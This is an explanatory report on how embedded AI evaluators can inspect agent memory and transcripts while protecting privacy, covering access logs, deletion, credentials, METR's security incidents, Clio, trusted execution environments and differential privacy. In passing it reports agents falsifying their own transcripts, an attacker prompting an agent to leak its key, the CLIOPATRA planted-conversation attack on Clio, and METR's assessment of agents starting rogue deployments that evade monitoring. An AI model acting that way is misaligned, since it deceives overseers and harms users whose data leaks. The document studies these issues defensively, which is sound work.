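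Requiring inspectors to use approved devices keeps copies of the records off personal laptops and cloud drives. OpenAI's terms require subcontractors to manage and encrypt the computers they use, to be able to wipe them remotely, and to disable or tightly control external drives. Blocking external drives would have hampered the Canadian repair technicians who copied customers' revealing pictures to external devices. Having inspectors read the records in a room on the company's premises gives stronger protection because the records never leave, although an inspector could still memorise them.

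When the company supplies the equipment, however, it can also monitor what Ruth searches for. OpenAI will provide the devices and workspace for Transluce's pilot. Evaluators who work on a company's equipment may also be unable to use their usual software, though Transluce has permission to use some of its own tools.

### The access log and the time limit

A log of every record Ruth opens discourages her from browsing out of curiosity, and after a leak it shows which users the company needs to warn. OpenAI requires its subcontractors to log only "privileged actions", meaning those that need special permissions, and to be able to trace them to a named person or an approved automated account. Such a log might not show that Ruth had opened an ordinary entry about Luis. If an AI agent reads records on Ruth's behalf, the log should list those too, under her name.

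Ruth must not be able to edit the log. Three of the Canadian technicians cleared the list of recently opened files after looking at private ones. The log should also identify entries by number, because a line such as "opened suspected dementia, L. Reyes" would itself reveal confidential information.

The developer can use the same log to work out what Ruth suspects. It might then prepare excuses, or fix the one fault she is about to find and leave similar ones alone. The log could instead go to a security officer who does not report to the team under inspection. Software could warn the officer about unusual behaviour, such as a bulk download. The developer's other staff would see the full log only after Ruth had finished.

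Time limits stop access from outlasting the job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how the group sent six people to OpenAI for four months, much longer than Transluce's visit. A short visit limits exposure but makes inspectors more likely to miss faults that are hard to find. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified transcripts. Deadlines should therefore be extendable for a recorded reason.

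Ending access has to include closing unused accounts and revoking unused keys. Under OpenAI's terms, a subcontractor must end a person's access within one business day of their leaving or changing role. If OpenAI or a customer controls the account, the subcontractor must notify that party within two hours.

In October 2026, an intruder used a key from a forgotten, inactive account to enter some internal test workspaces at Comet, which makes the AI evaluation platform Opik (Brinsa, 2026, *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*). The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces, but the intruder still obtained 29 keys to AI services.

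### Deleting the records and checking the findings

When Ruth finishes her inspection, she should return or delete everything she copied, so that nobody can steal it from her later. She also has to delete summaries, backups and anything else made from the transcripts, because these can expose people too. OpenAI's definition of customer data includes anything derived from a customer's material, such as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning.

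One way to delete the copies is to encrypt them from the start and later destroy the key. This works only if Ruth never made an unencrypted copy and nobody kept a spare key. OpenAI's subcontractors must document the disposal and provide evidence of it on request, but Ruth can't prove that no other copy exists. The developer can compare its record of the files she exported with its record of the files she destroyed, and ask about any missing from the second. If she worked in a closed room and exported nothing, she has little to prove about disposal.

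OpenAI's terms require subcontractors to retain OpenAI's confidential data for seven years unless the parties agree on another period. American auditors must also keep their papers for seven years. Subcontractors may retain customers' data only for as long as the plan for that job allows, or as long as the work or an approval requires. OpenAI's right to inspect a subcontractor's records and premises ends one year after the contract does, so the subcontractor could hold some confidential data for years afterward.

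Deletion also makes Ruth's conclusions harder to check. Suppose she read the records of 1,000 bookings and decided that the assistant's guesses about dementia had affected 60 of them. Keeping all the records would let others check this, but it would expose everyone in them in order to guard against a mistake in a few.

A second auditor could check Ruth's work before her access ends, in the same room and under the same rules. The auditor would reread all 60 positive cases and 59 chosen at random from the other 940. If none of the 59 was wrong, the auditor could be 95% confident that Ruth had missed fewer than 47 cases (5% of 940). That margin is wide compared with the 60 cases she found. Showing that she had missed fewer than ten would take a sample of about 240 records. Someone other than Ruth should choose the sample, because she could pick the cases she was sure about.

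Ruth could then leave with only her judgements, the record numbers and the files' digital fingerprints, while the developer keeps the originals for a fixed period. A lost file can't be recovered from its fingerprint, so for a serious incident an independent body could hold an encrypted copy while someone else held the key. The extra copy gives thieves another target, so keeping one would be excessive for a routine repair.

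Users may ask for deletion while an inspection is under way. If Dana Reyes has the booking company erase her data, Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires the company to tell everyone who received the data. Ruth may be unable to find Dana's entries if the company replaced names with codes, so the company should keep the list that links codes to customers and tell Ruth which codes to delete. If the entries are evidence in a legal claim, an exception in the GDPR may allow the company to keep them.

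### Passwords and keys in memory

The assistant's note about Luis includes Dana's login for the clinic portal. Anyone who reads the note learns private facts, but with the login they can also cancel Luis's appointments or download his medical file, and the clinic's records would show Dana as the person responsible. The risk grows as agents take on more accounts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects.

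Inspectors rarely need to see actual passwords. Before an inspector opens the logs, software can replace each credential with a label such as "clinic password A", using the same label wherever that password appears. The inspector can then see whether the AI agent used the right password or sent it to the wrong website, without being able to use the password. If the software misses a password, the inspector should not test it, because that would mean entering somebody's account.

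Whoever finds an exposed credential should have it revoked or changed, since hiding the text does not stop it from working. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, describes a case involving LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use. The company behind the tool accidentally published a file containing a master key in May 2026. It removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to get control of LiteLLM's code and released a version that stole users' credentials. The malicious version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

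Revoking a credential can interfere with the inspection. Once Dana changes her password, the assistant can't log in to the portal, and the fault under investigation may disappear or turn into a different one. If nobody outside the approved team has seen the password, the technician can record the fault before Dana changes it, but after a suspected leak she should change it immediately. The developer can revoke its own keys, but it needs Dana's help to revoke the clinic password and has to tell her what happened.

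Evaluation companies collect customers' keys because their software has to call the models it tests. On May 4, 2026, one of these companies, Braintrust, learned of suspicious behaviour in one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The intruders had probably accessed keys that customers use to run AI models. Braintrust locked the account and emailed its customers the next day. The prompt warning mattered because only the customers could cancel their keys. SecurityWeek quotes Braintrust's notice, which advised all customers to replace the organisation-level keys they used with it. Rescana's *Braintrust AWS Data Breach Prompts Urgent API Key Rotation* counts one customer confirmed as affected and three others that reported suspicious spikes in their AI use.

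### METR's confidentiality policy

METR, the evaluation group that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, has published more than most evaluators about how it keeps secrets. In a February 2026 description, METR says it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. The levels appear as prefixes on documents and Slack channels, so staff do not have to remember them.

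METR applies its strictest rules to information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR will test them and which company made them. It gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only researchers evaluating a model can run it or read its transcripts. They work on a private copy of METR's testing code because changes to the code could reveal something about the model.

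METR's list of likely slips includes some that people might not think of when reading a non-disclosure agreement. A meeting's title can appear on the screen outside the room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. If an evaluator truthfully denies having access to three companies' new models but refuses to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that the evaluator has access to the fourth. New staff therefore practise with a colleague who asks them sensitive questions in realistic settings. METR also records and reviews slips and near-misses, and praises people who handle confidential information carefully. This makes it easier for staff to admit a mistake while someone can still limit the damage.

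These rules restrict METR's work as well as what its staff can say. A colleague outside the evaluation can't read the transcripts and point out an error. The rules also hold back some remarks that would have helped the public. Staff may not comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official communications.

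METR's published policy mainly protects developers. It does not describe separate rules for users or bystanders, probably because METR mostly reads transcripts of its own tests. A group that inspected real users' memories would need to add such rules.

### METR's two security incidents

In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had attacked its systems twice that spring. Its account uses four categories of data:

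| Category | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already released | Nothing to expose |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models | Attackers stole one key in March; a bug in May made unpublished data reachable |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, and hidden chains of thought | The May bug made some outputs reachable, but METR believes the attackers did not read them |
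| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | METR believes the attackers reached none |

The March theft began on a personal cloud server where a researcher was running agents through an app largely written by an AI. The researcher had made the server accessible from the internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently turned off the login and left the server open for several days. An attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its key, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI company had given METR for free.

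METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge numbers of tokens and often produce odd errors. Not all users of its usage dashboard could see the requests the AI company had rejected for exceeding limits. Nobody was paying a bill, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. A bug in the tool could have let outsiders read unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly added outputs from sensitive ones.

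An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had also probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. To read the sensitive transcripts, they would have needed to exploit the bug, then find and download the right files without triggering an error message. METR had taken the tool offline during its first response and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers did not try the tool again.

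METR's conclusion is plausible, and its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft. But the evidence on the May attack depends on what METR's systems recorded. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier records had gaps.

The need-to-know rules worked in March, when the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the stolen key gave access only to public models. In May they failed because access depended on which database held a transcript, and some transcripts were in the wrong one. METR has separated its public websites from its internal systems. It reviews apps before researchers put them online, has tightened its rules on keeping its keys or data on personal equipment, and sends alerts about unusual spending where it can. It has also hired a security lead and made its credentials expire sooner.

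### Contractors who read conversations

Users can lose privacy through authorized access. In August 2025 Business Insider reported on contract workers who read people's conversations with Meta's chatbot to rate its answers. The workers said they had seen names, phone numbers and email addresses. One, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, estimated that more than half contained personal information. Meta said it had strict policies on access to personal data and limited what contractors could see.

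These reports come from the workers themselves, so they don't show how common such details are in conversations with Meta's chatbot. Vetting, named accounts and secure laptops can't solve the problem the workers describe, because they were authorised to read the conversations. Preventing it would have required removing the details before the workers saw the conversations, or giving them a task that needed less of each conversation.

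If a contractor leaks something, the people affected may hear about it late. OpenAI's terms give a subcontractor 24 hours to report a security incident to OpenAI, much less than HIPAA's 60 days. But the subcontractor may not tell the customer, a regulator or the people in the records unless OpenAI instructs it to or the law requires it. This rule can prevent contradictory notices, but it leaves Dana relying on a company that may be embarrassed by the leak. A fixed deadline for OpenAI to pass on the warning would reduce the risk of delay.

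### Observers, and a bar on working for rivals

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports two possible safeguards, described by a person familiar with talks between the companies and evaluators. Company employees could observe the evaluators at work, or the companies could bar an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

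An observer could stop Ruth from photographing a screen, but a managed device is an easier way to prevent most other copying, and an observer can't stop her from remembering what she read. With an observer present, the company would learn her suspicions as they formed, employees would speak less freely in front of a colleague, and Ruth might avoid asking awkward questions. The observer would also be one more person reading about Luis's supposed dementia. If a company insists on observers, they should come from its security staff, stay out of interviews and report only breaches of the access rules.

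A ban on working for rivals addresses leaks that observers can't stop. Its burden depends on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. OpenAI's subcontractors already accept the narrower version, under which individuals on a job need OpenAI's written approval to do similar work for another AI laboratory at the same time, but their employer may send other staff to do it.

If the bar applied to whole organisations, evaluators would quickly run short. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each leading AI company to embed several organisations with different expertise. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each took four, as OpenAI has, they would need 24 organisations under this bar. If the bar applied only to individuals, the same four organisations could serve all six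 companies with separate teams. That would still take 144 evaluators if each team had six people, like the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI.

An organisation-wide bar would also prevent useful comparisons, such as the study of four companies' internal models that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes. And a group that could work with only one company at a time would have more to lose by offending it.

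Barring Ruth from working for rival laboratories at the same time also does little if she can leave one on Friday and join another on Monday. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols. A few months away from direct rivals seems reasonable for someone who has seen training methods, because that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who has read only users' bookings knows little that would help a rival, so making them wait would shrink the pool of evaluators for almost no benefit.

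Evaluators can also become too close to the company they are inspecting. The interpretability company Goodfire is another of OpenAI's four embedded groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work. The open letter would rule out evaluators that an AI company owns or that have other significant business with one. Companies that want evaluators to stay away from their rivals should in turn agree not to offer the evaluators jobs or bid for their employers until the findings are public.

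## How software can inspect memory without people reading it

Vetting, named accounts and access logs are meant for cases where a person reads the records, but some questions can be answered without anyone reading them. If Ruth wants to know how often the booking assistant relied on a guess about dementia, a program could read every booking and give her only the total. She would learn nothing about Luis Reyes in particular, but she would have to trust whoever ran the program and trust that it read the bookings correctly.

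### Clio and its successor

Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings.
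3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again leaving out private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

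The estimated cost was about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad topics. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. People also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate, although summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. To test privacy, the team audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

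Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, and when it does, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Analysts can trace these results to individual accounts, and a few authorised staff can read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. In one case Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. A company that promises users "only software reads your logs" should therefore also say what happens after the software finds something.

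Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford and Oxford and evaluators at METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and its staff reviewed the results before handing them over. Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, misuse, its own confidential information or accuracy. It altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers why.

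Ruth could work in a similar way, but the company would still choose the sample, run the software and review the output. This arrangement suits research on how people use Claude better than an audit of whether Anthropic is telling the truth. Clio is also poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The minimum group size would remove such a case from the results.

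### How summaries mislead and leak

A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will answer even when a conversation contains no evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) uses the example of asking what each user thinks of running. Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a stationary activity. If Ruth asked "How did the assistant's guess about the patient's health affect this booking?", the model could report an effect for every booking. She should instead ask whether the guess affected the booking, and let the model answer "no" or "cannot tell".

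Anthropic also warns that Claude's descriptions tend to be uncharitable. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harms clearly. The published accuracy figures cover conversation topics, and Anthropic says nobody should cite them as the accuracy of judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings. It also advises against using the descriptions to measure how common a harm is.

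AI inspectors can also err in the other direction. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation often described the attacking agents too charitably. Because the bias can go either way, Ruth has to test her own model on her own question. Anthropic's partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. A closer test would use invented bookings made through the same assistant, some with the fault deliberately included. Models can pass such tests. When METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take without AI, the estimates correlated with developers' known times.

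Summaries can also leak information. Anthropic hides small categories, but readers can sometimes work out their size from the other figures. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the hidden category contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

For the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified no users, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size in response.

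A higher minimum would protect the booking company less. Its partner rate with Harbour Clinic could appear in hundreds of customers' memories, so a description that mentioned the rate would pass any test based on the number of users. Anthropic left business customers out of the pilot, which made this kind of leak unlikely there. An inspection of a deployed agent can't leave them out, so the deployer should be able to list secrets for the software to remove.

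### Hostile text in the records

A model that reads a record may also obey instructions hidden in it. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant conversations that make Clio reveal another person's diagnosis. They built a local copy of Clio, gave it 1,000 public conversations and one from an invented patient, and repeated the test for 100 patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom.

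With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients. A model that guessed from the same facts without seeing Clio's output was right for 22%, and the attacker's 39% includes some guesses. In a stricter version, the attacker answered only when the disease appeared in a matching summary, which gave answers for 17% of patients, all of them correct. At the first privacy layer, the Claude model was instructed to remove identifying details, but its notes still included the disease for 49% of the patients' conversations.

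The attack was much weaker on larger collections. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it worked on 2% of patients. Annamalai and colleagues consider even this a serious breach because the attacker can be certain of the answer. They also report that a model checking the summaries for private information missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and any planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial team worked from finished results, so it could not settle this disagreement.

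An attacker can get text into agent memory more easily, because Dana's assistant may save an email to her records even if the sender is a stranger with no account. In an investigation of an attack like EchoLeak, the hostile email is the evidence, so the inspector's model will read it. That model should have no tools and should answer in a fixed form such as "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Hostile text could still make the answer wrong, but it couldn't make the model copy Luis's supposed diagnosis into a report.

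### An auditor in a box

With Clio, users and outside inspectors have to trust the company that runs it. A trusted execution environment replaces some of that trust with a check on the software. It is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A 2026 open-source project, the "auditor in a box", puts a language model inside one. An inspection would go as follows:

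1. **Agreement.** The inspector and the developer sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the model, its instructions, any other code and the permitted output.
2. **Loading.** The machine loads the agreed software into the isolated area.
3. **Measurement.** The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
4. **Remote attestation.** The hardware signs the fingerprint. The inspector, who may be anywhere, compares it with the fingerprint of the published code.
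5. **Release of the key.** The records arrive encrypted, and only the attested software can get the key that decrypts them. In this project the box creates the key itself and ties it to that software on that chip.
6. **Analysis.** The box decrypts the records and the model answers the agreed questions.
7. **Filtered output.** Ordinary code, which hostile text can't persuade, blocks everything except the permitted answer.

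The filter can limit the output to a single yes or no. Even if the model malfunctions completely, that answer can't contain Dana's password. The plan also has to limit the number of questions, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one record among a million.

The project's developers built a prototype with a web page for writing and signing plans. In their example, a user uploads her chats, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The box checks that the company's question fits the plan, sorts the chats and releases the totals. A permanent public log records signatures, refusals and appeals, but not the underlying text. A party that believes the model wrongly flagged it can submit a correction or propose a second question, which the box also checks.

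The developers also propose a narrower form of zero data retention, in which an AI company stores none of a customer's conversations. A company that stores nothing can check each message as it arrives, but it can't notice when several harmless-looking requests add up to a dangerous one. Under the proposal, the company would store encrypted conversations that only the box could decrypt. The company could search them for the kinds of misuse named in the plan, and the box would reject any other search. The customer could no longer be sure that no copy exists. Poor security could still expose the encrypted logs, though a thief would also need the key to read them.

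Attestation proves which software ran, but not that the developer supplied every record or that the records are genuine. One commenter on the project objected that letting each party submit its own data makes tampering too easy, and suggested connecting the box directly to the data centre. The project's developers note that a box can show that an approved search took place, but not that the company ran no other search on another machine. They suggest that a human auditor with broad access set up the checks and return periodically to confirm that the checks still cover the real systems.

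Both sides can examine an open model, but either side can also rehearse an attack on a private copy until it works. The plan could authorise several models and have the box choose one at random, so an attacker would have to fool all of them. The commenter preferred a closed model but recognised that it could leak information through deliberate false alarms. Requiring a majority vote among five models from different suppliers would make such leaks harder.

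The hardware can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most thieves would struggle to get but a developer inspecting its own agents in its own building already has. An audit designed to work without trusting the developer should run on a machine that someone else controls.

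The prototype is not ready for real memories. In the demonstration, anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and nobody with a motive to break the prototype's protections has tested them yet.

### Hiding one person in a published count

Suppose Ruth's software finds that guesses about dementia affected 40 patients at a large clinic and one at a small clinic. Publishing the small clinic's count could identify that patient to anyone who knows the clinic. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to results before publication.

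Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of records, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore change the probability of any result only slightly. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The δ (delta) term, which is zero in this example, allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

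If each patient can change the count by at most one, Ruth can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. Its scale is the largest change one patient can make to the count, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

The published figure for the large clinic will fall between 34 and 46 about 95% of the time, so readers can still see a substantial problem. At the small clinic, a true count of one will appear as zero or less about 30% of the time, and a true count of zero will appear as one or more just as often. Suppose an employer knows about every other patient and thinks there is a 50% chance that Luis is in the count. The published number can raise that estimate to at most 62%, because e^0.5 is about 1.65.

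This protection weakens if one person contributes many sessions. If Luis has 20 affected bookings and Ruth counts bookings instead of patients, removing him changes the total by 20. With the original noise, the effective ε for Luis would be 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. To restore the original protection, Ruth has to limit how many sessions she counts per person and increase the noise to match:

| Most sessions counted per person | Standard deviation of the noise | Where a count of 40 will fall 95% of the time |
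|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 34 to 46 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 10 to 70 |
| 20 | 56.6 | −80 to 160 |

Counting each patient once is usually the best choice. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection. Ten releases at ε = 0.5 add up to an ε of 5, and anyone could average ten noisy versions of the same count to remove much of the noise.

A company can limit what each account contributes, but a bystander such as Luis may appear in Dana's account, her brother's and a carer's. The company can't limit his total contribution unless it can tell that all three accounts refer to the same man, and linking them would require it to build a more revealing file on him.

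Liu and colleagues applied differential privacy to a system like Clio. Their software groups conversations using a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops groups that appear too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword totals. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, never a conversation. The mathematical guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow its instructions, whereas Clio's protections offer no such guarantee. But the guarantee covers each conversation separately, so a person with many conversations gets weaker protection. A few keywords also contain much less information than a summary.

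Differential privacy suits Ruth's published report better than her investigation, because the noise that hides one patient also hides one serious failure. A person or program still has to compute the exact count before adding the noise. Both steps could happen inside a trusted execution environment, so that only the noisy result leaves it.

### Checking an agent as it runs

Software can also check how an agent handles data during the task, which may catch a problem before anyone needs to open the memory. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that runs on the user's computer and compares what an agent does with what a privacy policy allows.

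AudAgent uses four language models to translate a privacy policy into rules on which data the agent may collect, why, whom it may share them with and how long it may keep them. It keeps the categories of data that at least three models agree on. While the agent works, a local program scans its messages for personal data such as names and email addresses. AudAgent checks each use against the rules and can warn the user or block the action. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details but had forbidden it to disclose personal email addresses. AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to send one to a search tool.

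The researchers also asked agents built on models from four companies to handle a US Social Security number. All four refused to put it into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a file-saving tool, only the GPT-4o agent still refused. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. AudAgent blocked these disclosures with a built-in rule. Newer models may behave differently, but the test shows why a separate check is useful when an agent can't tell what a tool really does.

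AudAgent's main weakness is detecting personal data. In one set of 100 prompts, it found 75% of the items, and 14% of those it flagged were mistakes. In a harder set of 100 samples, it found 52%, and 36% of those it flagged were mistakes. A scanner that looks mainly for names and numbers would probably also miss the assistant's remark that Luis "probably has early dementia". Speed is not an obstacle, since AudAgent added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to a task.

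The tool monitors what leaves the user's computer, but not what a company does with the data afterwards, so it can't confirm that a company deleted a conversation after 30 days. An inspector could use its warnings to choose which sessions to open, but shouldn't assume that a session without warnings is safe.

### Findings that nobody can check

When no one may read the records, it is hard to tell whether software has described them correctly. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its pilot, where no one could read the conversations. It removed all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

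One compromise is to link each finding to the passage behind it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that cite sources. Each "receipt" uses digital fingerprints to tie a claim to an exact passage, the version of the source and the steps the agent took before making the claim. The researchers tried 1,280 substitutions, such as attaching a receipt to a different claim or run, and their checks caught 1,275.

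If Ruth's model reported 60 affected bookings and cited a passage for each, a second inspector could check a random 20 of those passages without reading the rest of those customers' memories. To find cases the model had missed, the inspector would still have to read some of the bookings it had cleared.

A valid receipt proves where a claim came from, but the passage it points to may not support the claim. A word-matching test accepted all 16 claims that Hu and colleagues designed to fool it, and a better test still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims. The method also works only if the transcript is recorded honestly. Agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts, and a valid receipt made afterwards could point to a false entry.

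### Whether machine reading is an intrusion

Anthropic's threat model for Insights defines privacy harm as disclosure, such as linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or learning a sensitive fact about them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* likewise emphasises that Clio extracts general patterns and omits private details. On this view, a program that reads Dana's note and reports only a total has not harmed her or Luis. Spam filters read nearly everyone's email, and few people feel watched by them. Without machine reading, a contractor might read the note instead, or there might be no inspection at all.

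Others consider it intrusive for software to read the data at all, whatever it reports. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may see Clio this way and trust AI assistants less as a result. European law gives this view some support. The GDPR treats automated analysis of personal data as processing, so a company needs a lawful basis for it even if no employee sees the data.

The low cost of software review is another reason for concern. Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of conversations, which protects most users by default. Software can read a conversation for about a twentieth of a cent, so a company can afford to have it read them all. Someone can also make the same software search for something else by rewriting its instructions. The auditor-in-a-box developers point out that a system looking for help with biological weapons could look for political opinions instead,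 and the people it monitors wouldn't see the change.

The disclosure view is convincing when the question is fixed and the software can release only a noisy total. Dana loses very little if software counts her booking once and nobody can trace the result to her. The view is much less convincing when a match leads to an account and then to a human reader, as in Clio's safety work. People who know this may avoid telling an assistant about an illness or a crime, and this harms them even if the software never flags them and nothing is disclosed.

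Machine reading should therefore require separate permission, though the conditions can be lighter than for human reading. The developer should tell users what the software looks for, what information it can output and when a person may open the record. Adding a new question should require the same approval as the first one.

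## What inspectors may publish and what they must report

Ruth's inspection of the booking assistant's records can lead to three kinds of disclosure, which need different rules. The public has an interest in her findings, which she can usually publish without names. Someone in danger may need a warning, which is often useless without a name. Dana Reyes might like to know that an auditor looked at her account, and only she should receive that notice.

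### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has given an unusually full account of what it agreed to leave out of a public report. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents it assessed from February and March could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

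METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, but no company had the right to approve this one. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

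The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving its use. Silent withdrawal can distort what the public learns. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. Readers would see one troubled company among eight, when the true figure was three among ten. Publishing the number of companies that started would show how many had left without naming them.

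METR placed a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, stating that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Like a financial auditor's opinion, such a statement can be clean, meaning that the missing passages would not change the conclusions, or qualified, meaning that they might. But METR acknowledges that deciding what was important was subjective, and that it did not qualify the statement when the companies removed several details supporting its key claims.

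In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Such marks are more useful to a sceptical reader than a single statement, because they show which conclusions the reader must take on trust.

METR also says that in 2026 it contested relatively few redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Dropping a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons has a greater downside, because the company with the weakest safeguards has less reason to improve them if nobody can tell which company it is.

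METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, covers conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. METR's account partly supports this argument. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies, but it still cannot do this work unless they give it access.

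### The dispute over who controls the report

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

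*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the timeline and the companies' replies. The two sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

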